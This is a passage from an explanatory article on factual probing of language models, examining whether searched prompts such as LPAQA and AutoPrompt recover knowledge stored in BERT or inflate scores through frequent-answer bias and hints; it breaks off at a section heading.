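# Optimized prompts in factual probing and whether they reveal or create knowledge

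## How fill-in-the-blank prompts measure what a model knows

A factual probe counts how many facts a language model completes correctly. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict words by training on very large collections of text. Much of that text is about real people, places and things, so training stores some of its facts in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To find out which facts, researchers write a sentence with a gap in it, such as "Dante was born in ___", and check which word the model gives the highest probability. If the word is "Florence", they count the fact as known. Such a sentence is called a cloze prompt, after a fill-in-the-gap exercise from the 1950s.

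Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned the idea into a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to test whether a language model could stand in for a database of facts. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, counted 44 datasets for factual probing and named LAMA the most prominent of those that test general knowledge.

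### From a database entry to a blank

LAMA is built from fact triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Most of them come from *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), a larger dataset that matches 11 million entries from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, with the opening passages of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles. For example, one entry is (Andorra, official language, Catalan), and the Wikipedia article on Andorra states the same fact. A model whose training text included Wikipedia therefore had the chance to learn these facts.

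For LAMA, Petroni and colleagues kept 41 T-REx relations and sampled at most 1,000 facts for each, for a total of 34,039. They wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "X was born in Y". Replacing X with a fact's subject and Y with a blank turns that fact into a cloze prompt. LAMA also has smaller parts from three other sources, but Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) observe in *BEAR* that later work has mostly used only the T-REx part.

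Most of the early studies probed BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). They trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. In each text, they picked 15% of the positions at random, hid the words at most of them, and had the network predict the original word at each picked position from the text on both sides. Because this training already teaches BERT to fill in blanks, a factual probe needs no further training.

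BERT processes text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is one token, while a rarer word is split into several, so "Marais" becomes "Mara" and "is". For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version, BERT-base) and adds numbers that mark the token's position to produce an input vector. All later computation uses these vectors and produces, at the blank, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The network does not check whether an input vector belongs to a real token. In *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) fed BERT single vectors that stood for whole persons, such as the actor Jean Marais, and the unchanged network processed them like any other input vectors.

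Every answer in LAMA must be a single token. Petroni and colleagues chose this because longer answers require extra settings, such as how to compare candidates of different lengths, which would make the results harder to interpret. They also restricted the candidates to about 21,000 tokens that all the models in their study shared. Wiland and colleagues calculate that the standard BERT vocabulary splits 32% of the names of UN member states into multiple tokens, so those countries can't be answers. The fill-in-the-blank format also excludes models that write from left to right, such as GPT. To compare both kinds of model, Wiland and colleagues wrote out a full sentence for each possible answer and checked whether the true one got the highest probability.

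The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of facts for which the model's most probable answer is the correct one. If relation r has n_r facts and the model gets c_r of them right, then

A = (1/41) × Σ (c_r / n_r)

with the sum running over the 41 relations. A relation with a few hundred facts therefore weighs as much as one with a thousand. What counts as correct is a little murky where several answers are true. Germany borders nine countries, and LAMA may expect "Poland". Petroni and colleagues struck the other listed answers from the candidates before ranking, whereas Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, accepted one answer per fact and left it at that.

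With the handwritten prompts, BERT-base scored 31.1% and the larger BERT-large scored 32.3%. These scores looked impressive in 2019 because a conventional system for extracting facts from text scored only 33.8%, even though Petroni and colleagues had given it sentences that stated the facts being tested.

### Why a low score might hide knowledge

Petroni and colleagues noticed that other wordings worked better than their own for some relations, and concluded that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. Jiang and colleagues made the reasoning explicit and based a research programme on it.

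Suppose a model has a share K of the facts in a test, and scores A(t) when a researcher asks with a set of prompts t. A right answer shows that the model has the fact, since the answer could not have come from anywhere else. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the fact, or that the prompt failed to bring it out, for example because the training text said "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu" and the researcher asked with "was born in". So A(t) can be lower than K but never higher. If this holds for every t, it also holds for the best one, so prompts that score higher bring the measurement closer to K. Jiang and colleagues call this tightening the bound. This is the argument for prompt search, which means any procedure that picks or adjusts prompts by how well they produce the desired answers.

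Some of BERT-large's errors in the sample outputs that Petroni and colleagues print do not look like plain ignorance. The model completes "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" where the database has "dog", and it gives an Australian politician's party as "Labour" instead of "Labor". For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it scores "Rome" and the correct "Florence" almost equally. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, found the same problem across a whole relation. The template for that relation ends in "is affiliated with the ___ religion", which invites "Christian" or "Islamic", but the expected answers are "Christianity" and "Islam".

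Newer models still answer some prompts wrongly when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model chose between two candidates and also answered direct questions about the two facts that decided the choice. The model answered both questions correctly for 76.34% of the items, but it still chose the wrong candidate on 18.99% of those. Strict marking also makes models appear to know less than they do. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), "marble" counts as a wrong answer for the material of the Washington Square Arch because the database lists "Tuckahoe marble". Allowing only answers that the database lists for the relation raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, by 7.4 points on one test set. Some of that gain may be luck, because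 a shorter list of candidates also makes guessing easier.

### The premise about right answers

The clause about right answers is the weak point because it assumes that the prompt supplies none of the answer. If the prompt does supply some of it, A(t) can exceed K, and the highest-scoring prompt may be the one that adds the most information rather than the one that elicits the most knowledge from the model.

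It is fairly safe to assume that a handwritten template does not supply the answers itself. "X was born in Y" names no city, and its author did not adjust it to the answers. Researchers had two reasons to assume the same of searched prompts. First, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, compared prompting with the older method of training a small classifier on a network's internal states. The classifier has its own parameters and can learn the task by itself, which produces false positives. A prompt adds very little to the model, so they treated its score as a lower bound on what the model knows. Second, the facts used for the search do not overlap with the facts used for the test. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, stated the reasoning behind this: learning where Dante was born should not help predict where John Donne was born. They then showed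 that prompt search can still learn from its training facts.

Even when a prompt has not been optimized by search, it can be hard to tell what it contributes. Adolphs and colleagues gave BERT-large the prompt "Rodmarton is a ___". Rodmarton is an English village, but the top answers were "farmer" and "businessman". When they put a sentence in front saying that a certain airport is an airport, the top answers became "town" and "village". With "Nantmor is a village" in front, "village" rose to 75.5%. Adolphs and colleagues take the airport result as proof that BERT already knew what Rodmarton was and that the bare template failed to retrieve this knowledge. The added sentences may instead have supplied useful information, since the airport sentence suggests that the subject is probably a place and the Nantmor sentence contains the answer. Ten such examples, chosen for their similarity to the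 subject, raised BERT-large's score on the T-REx facts to 44.8%, which is consistent with both explanations.

### How far guessing gets

A prompt can produce correct answers that don't reflect knowledge stored in the model. LAMA has had two other sources of such answers from the start, and they affect handwritten prompts too.

The answers in LAMA are very unevenly spread. Wikidata has entries for many small Antarctic islands, so "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents. "French" is the right answer to 60% of the questions about native language. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a system would score 22.0% if it ignored the subject and always gave a relation's most frequent object. They took the frequencies from the test facts themselves, so no constant answer can score higher. Zhong and colleagues took the most frequent object from a separate set of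 training facts, which is the majority answer in the strict sense, and got 17.3%.

Based on these numbers, 41 prompts that each make the model produce one fixed word, whatever the subject, could score up to 22.0% on a model that knows nothing about any of the subjects. K is zero for that model, so the score would not be a lower bound on K.

Zhong and colleagues set the two scores side by side for the different kinds of relation:

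| Facts | Example | BERT-base, handwritten prompts | Always the most frequent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject per object (2 relations) | capital of | 68.0% | 1.8% |
| Many subjects per object (23 relations) | place of birth | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| Many subjects, many objects (16 relations) | shares border with | 24.7% | 22.0% |
| All 41 relations | | 31.1% | 22.0% |
| LAMA-UHN | | 21.8% | 23.8% |

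BERT-base scores far higher on capitals than any constant answer could, so it has almost certainly learned something about particular countries and cities. On the 16 many-to-many relations, its lead is under three points. BERT may well know some of the facts that a constant answer also gets right, such as that a particular Frenchman speaks French, so subtracting 22.0 from 31.1 does not measure its knowledge. The baseline shows only that a score in the twenties proves little. Jiang and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that computes accuracy for each distinct object and then averages the results, so that "Antarctica" counts once however many islands have it as their answer. The constant answer drops to 2.2% by that measure.

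The last row of the table concerns the other source, the subject's name. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, also a French actor, and identified the French actor Kad Merad as a speaker of Kurdish. Poerner and colleagues compare BERT to a friend at a quiz who seems well informed after the first answer, but then answers the question about Ceccaldi with "Italian, I guess". A model can score well by guessing from names without knowing anything about the people.

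LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names", uses two filters to remove facts whose answers can be guessed from the subject's name. The first deletes every fact whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as in (Apple Watch, manufacturer, Apple), and this alone removes 81% of the manufacturer facts. The second covers facts about people, in relations such as birthplace, nationality and native language. For Jean Marais, BERT is prompted to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais", and the fact is deleted if the right answer is among the top three for either name. In the T-REx part, the two filters together cut the average relation from about 830 facts to about 661. BERT-base scores 21.8% on the remaining facts, less than the constant answer does.

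That result is perhaps a little too harsh. The second filter removes Jean Marais whether or not BERT knows who he was, so LAMA-UHN excludes some real knowledge along with the guesses. Poerner and colleagues claim only that a correct answer about such a name is not enough evidence that BERT knows the fact. Petroni and colleagues had already warned that BERT might answer correctly because it had learned which words tend to occur together, not what the sentences say.

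A single correct answer is still weak evidence that a model knows a fact, even for much later models. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models from four families on 4,411 factual and mathematical items, asking each in several wordings, formats, contexts and languages. One answer changed from Mexico to Pakistan when only the surrounding context changed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they split the items it had answered correctly in their original form by how much the network's internal state moved between versions. Accuracy on further versions was 83.8% for the steadier items and 66.3% for the others. Knowing a fact therefore seems to be a matter of degree, which the lower-bound argument, with its single number K, does not allow for.

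BERT-base scored 31.1% with prompts that nobody had tuned. Starting in late 2019, researchers replaced these with prompts found by search and got higher scores on the same 34,039 facts without changing the network. The higher scores could mean that the new prompts recovered more of the knowledge stored in the model, or that some of the answers came from the prompts themselves.

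## Prompts mined from Wikipedia and paraphrased

Jiang and colleagues, in a study published in 2020, were among the first to try prompt search. They collected alternative prompts for each LAMA relation, chose among them by how many known facts the model got right with each, and raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 39.6%. They released the prompts as LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive). Most of the prompts read like ordinary English, so LPAQA is a favorable case for the view that a searched prompt only brings out knowledge already in the model.

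### Finding new wordings

Mining relies on the idea that when a sentence mentions both the subject and object of a known fact, the words around them often express the relation. Jiang and colleagues took pairs such as Barack Obama and Hawaii, collected the Wikipedia sentences that contain both names, and reduced each sentence to a template in one of two ways.

The simpler method keeps the words between the names, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", because the most important word comes before both names. The other method handles such sentences with a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which. The shortest grammatical path from France to Paris runs through "of", "capital" and "is". The template is everything from the leftmost word on that path to the rightmost, which gives "capital of x is y". The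 procedure discards templates that have more than ten words or contain only function words and punctuation, then keeps the 40 most frequent for each relation. It doesn't check that a sentence states the fact, so some templates have little to do with the relation.

Jiang and colleagues paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back into English, so "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y". For each template, a translation system produced seven German versions, then seven English versions of each German one, for 49 candidates. They scored each candidate by multiplying the probabilities of the two translations and kept the highest-scoring ones.

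They measured each prompt's accuracy on about 950 subject-object pairs per relation from Wikidata, none of which appear in LAMA. The simplest way to choose a prompt is to take the one with the highest accuracy on these training facts.

### Combining the prompts

BERT may have read about one person's birthplace in one kind of sentence and about another's in a different kind, so a single prompt might never suit all the facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore also combined prompts in a weighted ensemble. For a subject x and prompts t_1 to t_T, each candidate answer y gets the score

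s(y) = Σ w_i × log P(y | x, t_i)

where P(y | x, t_i) is the probability that BERT gives to y when asked with prompt t_i. The weights w_i are positive and add up to 1, and the answer with the highest score wins. Each relation has its own weights, which Jiang and colleagues adjusted to make the right answers to the training facts as probable as possible. With 40 prompts for each of 41 relations, that comes to 1,640 adjustable numbers. BERT itself stays as it was.

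Their example is DirectX, Microsoft's software for running games and multimedia on Windows. With the handwritten prompt, BERT gives Intel as the developer. The log probabilities for the two companies are:

| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten: "DirectX is developed by ___" | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| Mined: "___ released the DirectX" | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| Paraphrased: "DirectX is created by ___" | −2.23 | −2.30 |
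| Average with equal weights | −2.07 | below −2.18 |

A log probability of −1.06 corresponds to about 35%, and −2.21 to about 11%. Intel isn't among the five most probable answers to the mined prompt, so its log probability there must be below −3.19, the value for fifth-place Sony. This low value puts Microsoft ahead in the average, even though the handwritten prompt makes Intel three times as probable as Microsoft. Averaging logarithms lets a single prompt nearly rule out an answer, because one very low probability greatly lowers the answer's score.

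BERT had probably learned some connection between DirectX and Microsoft, since Microsoft was its second choice even with the handwritten prompt. But the mined prompt also changed the kind of company BERT predicted. The handwritten prompt's other candidates were IBM, Google and Nokia, while the mined prompt's included Sega and Sony, perhaps because "released" suits publishers of games and software better than chip makers. A prompt like that would favor Microsoft for many other products too, so the correct answer may not show that BERT had already learned who made DirectX.

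### The scores

Jiang and colleagues tried four mixtures of mined, paraphrased and handwritten prompts. The table gives the highest score any mixture reached on ordinary accuracy and on their stricter measure, which averages accuracy over distinct answers.

| Method | BERT-base, ordinary | BERT-base, distinct answers | BERT-large, ordinary | BERT-large, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 31.1% | 22.8% | 32.3% | 25.7% |
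| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 22.8% | 39.4% | 28.1% |
| Weighted ensemble | 39.6% | 26.6% | 43.9% | 30.7% |
| Any prompt correct | 52.6% | 38.0% | 56.1% | 42.2% |

For BERT-base, the best single prompts came from paraphrasing the handwritten ones. Used singly, mined prompts were barely better than handwritten ones (31.4%), but they gained far more from being weighted and combined (38.9%). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the mined prompts.

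### Counting a fact if any prompt gets it

The last row of the table counts a fact as correct if at least one prompt produces the answer. Jiang and colleagues call this the oracle score and use it to show how much choosing perfectly among their prompts could gain. Reaching 52.6% in practice would mean picking the right prompt for each fact without knowing the answer, whereas the oracle score is calculated by checking each prompt's output against the answer in the database.

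This makes the score a poor measure of knowledge. If each of a relation's 40 prompts always produced a different fixed word, such as "French" or "Italian", together they would get every fact whose answer is one of those words. Lucky guesses also add up. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, 40 independent guesses include a right one 87% of the time. Real prompts are far from independent, so the effect is smaller, but adding prompts can never lower the score.

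Jiang and colleagues tried searching for prompts with gradients but dropped the method because it was unstable. Instead, they refined their prompts by replacing one word at a time with the word to which BERT assigned the highest probability across the training facts. The any-prompt score rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but the usable scores fell, from 31.9% to 30.2% for the best single prompt and from 38.1% to 37.5% for the weighted ensemble.

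The any-prompt criterion is still in use, with more safeguards. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) applied it to wrong answers from the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They treat knowledge as accessible if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the wrong answers met this criterion. They checked that the paraphrases contained no hints and did not make the correct answer more likely, but checking for hints does not rule out lucky guesses. They also point out that adding prompts can change a label from "inaccessible" to "accessible" but never the reverse, so their labels depend on how many prompts they try.

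Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, roughly estimate the role of luck by running the same test on false facts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 34.4% of true facts with one randomly chosen wording and 54.8% when success with any wording counted. For false facts, the share rose only from 1.3% to 3.3%, so most of the 20-point gain on true facts is probably not due to chance. The comparison may still miss guesses at common answers, which are right for many of the true facts.

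### The case that BERT already knew

A phrase mined from Wikipedia probably appeared in BERT's training data between similar pairs of names. Neither the phrase nor a paraphrase of it normally contains the answer, and 40 weights per relation are far too few to store the birthplaces of hundreds of people.

Jiang and colleagues report their largest gain for religion, where "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion". The second prompt is the handwritten one, and its wording favors "Christian" over "Christianity", a failure that has nothing to do with knowledge.

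Guessing might still explain much of that gain, because the most frequent religion is the right answer to 53.7% of these questions. Zhong and colleagues provide a way to check. They fitted three models to training facts to find which LAMA answers could be guessed from those facts alone, and scored the prompts separately on the rest. For religion, the guessable facts are the 254 whose answer is the most frequent one. On the other 219, the handwritten prompt got 1.4% right and LPAQA's paraphrased prompt got 35.6%. Always giving the same answer could not produce that score, so here the new wording does seem to have recovered knowledge that the old one missed.

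The ensemble's weights also carry over between models. Jiang and colleagues fitted them on BERT-large and used them on BERT-base, which scored 40.1%, compared with 39.6% using weights fitted on BERT-base itself. BERT-large lost only 1.7 points when it used the weights fitted on BERT-base. If the weights had depended on quirks of one network, they should have worked much less well on the other.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Both versions of BERT learned from the same text, and Jiang and colleagues fitted both sets of weights to the same training facts, so a preference for answers that are common in those facts would transfer just as well as good wording. Transfer is also much worse between less similar models. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested LPAQA's single prompts on 15 models, using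 a smaller set of facts that suited all their vocabularies. The average score was 22.0% with handwritten prompts and 28.7% with prompts chosen separately for each model, but only 24.0% with prompts chosen on BERT-large. Excluding BERT-large itself, the prompts chosen on it scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the handwritten ones.

That drop doesn't prove that the prompts supplied answers, either. Models that read different text may simply respond best to different phrases.

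### Gains from frequent answers

The weighted ensemble raised BERT-base's ordinary accuracy by 8.5 points. When accuracy was calculated separately for each distinct answer and then averaged, the ensemble raised it by 3.8 points, from 22.8% to 26.6%, and the best single prompt didn't improve it.

Ordinary accuracy can rise while accuracy averaged over distinct answers falls. For example, a test might cover 60 people whose native language is French, 20 who speak Italian and 20 who speak Dutch. A prompt that gets 60% of each group right scores 60% on both measures. A prompt biased toward French might get all 60 French speakers right but only five people in each of the other groups. Ordinary accuracy would then rise to 70%, while the average over the three languages would fall to 50%. Similarly, with the best single mined prompts, BERT-base's ordinary accuracy rose from 31.1% to 31.4%, while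 its accuracy over distinct answers fell from 22.8% to 20.7%.

Jiang and colleagues note that they fitted the ensemble's weights to individual training facts, which favors common answers. The remaining 3.8 points are harder to attribute to guessing, since a constant answer scores almost nothing on this measure. The measure can also understate a real improvement, because it weights an answer that occurs once the same as one that occurs hundreds of times. Other researchers later addressed the imbalance directly by building tests with evenly distributed answers.

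On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names, Jiang and colleagues report that BERT-base's score rises from 21.3% to 29.4%, almost as large a gain as on the full set. They conclude that their method retrieves knowledge that the names don't give away, but a constant answer still scores 23.8% on LAMA-UHN.

Rewording a prompt can raise the score without recovering any knowledge. In the LPAQA study, changing "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" raised accuracy on athletes' positions by 23.2 points. In a breakdown by Zhong and colleagues, the new prompt got 56.7% of the facts right when the answer was "midfielder", the most frequent answer for this relation, but only 0.2% of the other 555, or about one fact. BERT seems to have learned very little about individual players, and the new preposition mostly made "midfielder" its default answer.

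They found a similar effect in the relation for positions that people have held, such as bishop. The handwritten prompt is "x has the position of ___", and LPAQA's version adds the word "a" before the blank. BERT answered "bishop" in 9.5% of cases with the handwritten prompt and in 50.9% with the extra "a", although "bishop" is the right answer in only 27.3%. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 16.1%, but it stayed at 5.1% on the facts that could not be guessed from the training data.

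A reader comparing the two prompts would not suspect that one contains information about bishops. The "a" may matter because English usually omits the article in phrases like "the position of president", so including it favors other kinds of words. Whatever the mechanism, the search would favor this version because "bishop" is also the most frequent answer in the training facts, and a prompt that produces it more often gets more of them right. Keeping the training and test facts separate doesn't prevent this, because the same answer is common in both.

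A weighted ensemble can learn such a preference even more directly. Suppose one prompt, t_j, produces nearly the same probabilities for every subject. Its term in the formula, w_j × log P(y | x, t_j), then depends almost entirely on the answer y, so it favors some answers over others regardless of the subject. If the favored answers are common in the training facts, fitting the weights will tend to increase w_j.

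Some of the prompts also contain words that hint at the answer. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, object to "x is elected y", a mined prompt that beat the handwritten one by 7.9 points on positions held. The word "elected" rules out jobs such as professor and favors ones such as president. In the ensemble for religion, the prompt with the second-largest weight is "y tirthankara x". A tirthankara is a supreme teacher in Jainism, so the prompt favors that religion whoever the subject is. Such hints don't always help. Zhong and colleagues found that LPAQA's top prompts for occupation include "___ and actors x", which mentions one of the most common occupations. Yet BERT-base scored 0.0% on that relation with LPAQA's prompt and 0.6% with the handwritten one.

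LPAQA's single prompts did little for BERT-base on relations where guessing a frequent answer doesn't help. They scored 65.0% on the two relations between countries or regions and their capitals, compared with 68.0% for the handwritten prompts. On place of birth, the relation in the Dante example, both scored 21.1%. Handwritten prompts such as "x was born in y" may already be about as good as a prompt can be for these relations, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the gains on other relations came from guessing.

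Natural wording alone doesn't explain the higher scores either. When Wu and colleagues drew prompts at random from LPAQA and tried them on four later open models, the mined ones extracted 32% of the facts and the handwritten ones 45%. A typical phrase from Wikipedia works less well as a prompt than one a person writes for the purpose. On BERT, the mined prompts scored higher than the handwritten ones only after Jiang and colleagues used known answers to choose and weight them.

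## Prompts assembled token by token with gradients

LPAQA took its prompts from sentences, so it could only choose among phrases that somebody might write. AutoPrompt (Shin et al., 2020) allows any sequence of tokens from BERT's vocabulary. It scored about 43% on LAMA with one short prompt per relation, compared with 34.1% for LPAQA's best single prompts and 31.1% for the handwritten ones. Most of its prompts look like nonsense, so it is hard to tell from reading them what they contribute to the answers.

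### How the search works

AutoPrompt puts the subject first, then a fixed number of slots, then the blank. With five slots, the template is

x T₁ T₂ T₃ T₄ T₅ ___

All the facts of a relation use the same five tokens. Every slot starts with BERT's marker for a blank, and the search then replaces the tokens one at a time while BERT's parameters stay fixed.

Trying every token in a single slot would mean running BERT about 30,000 times on each batch of facts. Shin and colleagues use a gradient to shorten the list. The gradient g records how fast the log probability of the correct answers would change if each number in the slot's input vector moved slightly. Write e_old for the input vector of the token now in the slot and e_w for that of a possible replacement w. The estimated effect of the swap is then

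(e_w − e_old) · g

The term e_old · g is the same for every replacement, so the tokens can be ranked by e_w · g alone. Computing g takes one forward and one backward pass, and the products for the whole vocabulary add little computation.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the vector, and swapping one token for another changes it a lot. The search therefore takes the k highest-ranked tokens, runs BERT with each on a second batch of training facts, and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most probable. Then it moves on to another replacement. At the end of each round it tests the current prompt on a separate set of facts, and it returns the prompt that did best on those. When Zhong and colleagues ran the search themselves, they used 1,000 rounds per relation.

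Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. Because the search might "cheat" by putting common answers into the prompt, they barred proper nouns from the slots, along with every token that was a correct answer in the training facts.

Five tokens can't hold many facts. Choosing one token out of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so a five-token prompt carries at most 75 bits. But 15 bits are enough to specify one answer from the same vocabulary.

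### Why the reported scores differ

Shin and colleagues report 42.9% with five tokens and 43.3% with seven. Zhong and colleagues re-evaluated the released five-token prompts and got 42.2%. They suspect the results differ because the two teams allowed slightly different sets of words as answers.

The differences are much larger for single relations than for the totals. On the record labels of musicians, Shin and colleagues report 43.8% for the optimized prompt and Zhong and colleagues report 4.2%, although both give 9.6% for the handwritten prompt. A different answer list seems unlikely to explain the gap, but the released prompt may come from another run of the search. One label is the right answer to 37.5% of these questions, so the score may depend mostly on whether a run finds a prompt that favors that label.

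Rakotonirina and colleagues report a higher figure for BERT-base, 50.1%, but they use a smaller set of facts, on which the handwritten prompts also score higher, at 34.8%.

Because LAMA's facts follow a slightly different distribution from the ones they collected, Shin and colleagues also tested the prompts on held-out facts from their own collection. AutoPrompt's five-token score rose to 45.4% on these facts, while the handwritten prompts fell to 26.4%. AutoPrompt's lead grew from about 12 points to 19.

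Shin and colleagues concluded from the LAMA result that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested. On that reading, an odd prompt expresses the relation in a form that works better for BERT than English does. The search may instead have found tokens that push BERT toward answers that are common in the training data, which would also explain why the lead grew on facts that resembled the training facts. Shin and colleagues partly concede this, writing that when one answer dominates the training data, the prompts often just make that answer more likely.

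### Prompts that produce one answer

For positions that people have held, AutoPrompt produced the prompt "x explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___". With this prompt, BERT predicts "bishop" for all 892 subjects in the test.

The prompt passed the filter because it contains no answer and no proper noun. But the word right before the blank is "consecrated", and a church makes someone a bishop by consecrating them. Excluding the answers does little because the vocabulary still contains many words that strongly suggest them.

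Zhong and colleagues found six relations, including this one, for which the AutoPrompt prompt produces the most frequent training answer more than 95% of the time. For musical genre, "x freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___" produces "jazz", perhaps because acid jazz is a style of music. For athletes' positions, "x played colors skier ↔ defensive ___" produces "midfielder". For occupations, "x supporters studied politicians musician turned ___" produces "politician". This last prompt contains the plural of its answer, which the filter presumably missed because "politicians" and "politician" are different tokens.

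The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on some of the relations. The last two columns leave out the facts that Zhong and colleagues could guess with models fitted only to the training facts.

| Relation | All facts, handwritten | All facts, AutoPrompt | Harder to guess, handwritten | Harder to guess, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position held | 8.0% | 27.2% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Genre | 0.8% | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
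| Position played | 0.5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Native language | 72.2% | 79.7% | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Capital of | 73.8% | 56.2% | 73.7% | 56.0% |
| Subclass of | 30.7% | 54.9% | 29.3% | 39.5% |
| Citizenship | 0.0% | 45.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

On genre, the score rises by more than 54 points without any improvement on the 396 facts that are harder to guess. The result for native language is perhaps more worrying. The searched prompt scores higher overall but loses 15.5 points on the harder facts, probably because it favors French too strongly. It made some of BERT's knowledge harder to reach, yet anyone who saw only the total would conclude that it had recovered knowledge.

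For citizenship, by contrast, the optimized prompt seems to draw the answer from the model rather than supply it. The handwritten prompt is "x is ___ citizen", where an adjective fits best. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT answered "Danish", but LAMA accepts only country names, so no adjective can be right. AutoPrompt's version is "x m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___". The first half is gibberish, but a country name fits after "internationally representing", and BERT now answers "Norway". Always predicting the same country could not produce the 43.1% score on the harder facts. BERT may still be guessing from Scandinavian-sounding names, but that guess would come from the model, and the prompt would only specify the kind of answer.

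Over all 41 relations, AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the guessable facts and by 2.4 points on the others. Even if BERT had learned some of the guessable facts, the small gain on the others makes it hard to attribute the 11-point gain on LAMA mostly to recovered knowledge.

### Odd prompts that carry meaning

In another experiment, Shin and colleagues put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt, then falsified it. One sentence said that the actor Ryo Kase was born in Yorkshire instead of Yokohama, which made "Yorkshire" the correct response. They searched for new prompts on the falsified data. With these, BERT gave the altered answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% with handwritten prompts and 30.8% with LPAQA's. The replacements were random, which should make it much less useful to favor a common answer, so the prompts must have helped BERT pick the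 right item out of the sentence. This shows that a garbled prompt can direct a model to information in its input, but not that such prompts reach facts stored in the parameters.

Rakotonirina and colleagues measured how close AutoPrompt's prompts are in meaning to the handwritten ones. They represented each prompt by word vectors from a separate system and checked whether it was closer to the handwritten prompt for its own relation than to those for other relations. Prompts found with BERT-base clearly were, while those found with the medium-sized GPT-2 were not. Across six ways of running the search, the correlation between accuracy and closeness in meaning was above 0.9.

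That supports the view that effective prompts express the relation, but there are only six data points, and both explanations can be true of the same prompt. The jazz prompt contains the word "genre", but a prompt can be on topic and still produce the same answer every time.

Later work searched for garbled prompts that imitate ordinary instructions, where there is no frequent answer to exploit. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 instructions and had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, write 100 responses to each. They then searched for tokens that made those responses as probable as possible. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is a descendant of AutoPrompt's. They scored a prompt p against the original p* by

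D = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where d runs over the responses. A score of zero means that the two prompts make the responses equally probable on average.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It scored 3.7, while a fluent guess by GPT-4, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", scored 19.4. GPT-4's guess omits the request for two ways. The garbled prompt keeps "aerate soil" and "ways" and includes "két", which is Hungarian for "two", so the odd tokens carry part of the instruction here. However, the most successful searches started from GPT-4's guess, so some of the readable words may be left over from it.

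In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed 208 such prompts, each ten tokens long. Each prompt made Pythia-6.9B, an open model that writes from left to right, produce a particular continuation. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output, perhaps because the search has to fill all ten slots. Some of the other tokens were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. A third group behaved more like keywords and had only a few possible substitutes, often related ones, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

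Replacing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. One prompt containing "Phoenix" produced a text about the largest city in Arizona, and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" produced a text about the largest city in Canada. If the prompt were a meaningless string that happened to trigger a memorized output, replacing a word should not change the output in this way.

The last token mattered most and could almost never be deleted or replaced. It also tended to form an ordinary English sequence with the first word of the output, such as "consecrated" before "bishop" or "internationally representing" before the name of a country. Most neighboring tokens inside the prompts, by contrast, never occur together in Pythia's training text. The same mechanism can therefore narrow the answer to the right kind of thing or to one particular word, probably depending on how unevenly the answers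 are distributed in the search's training facts.

### How models process unreadable prompts

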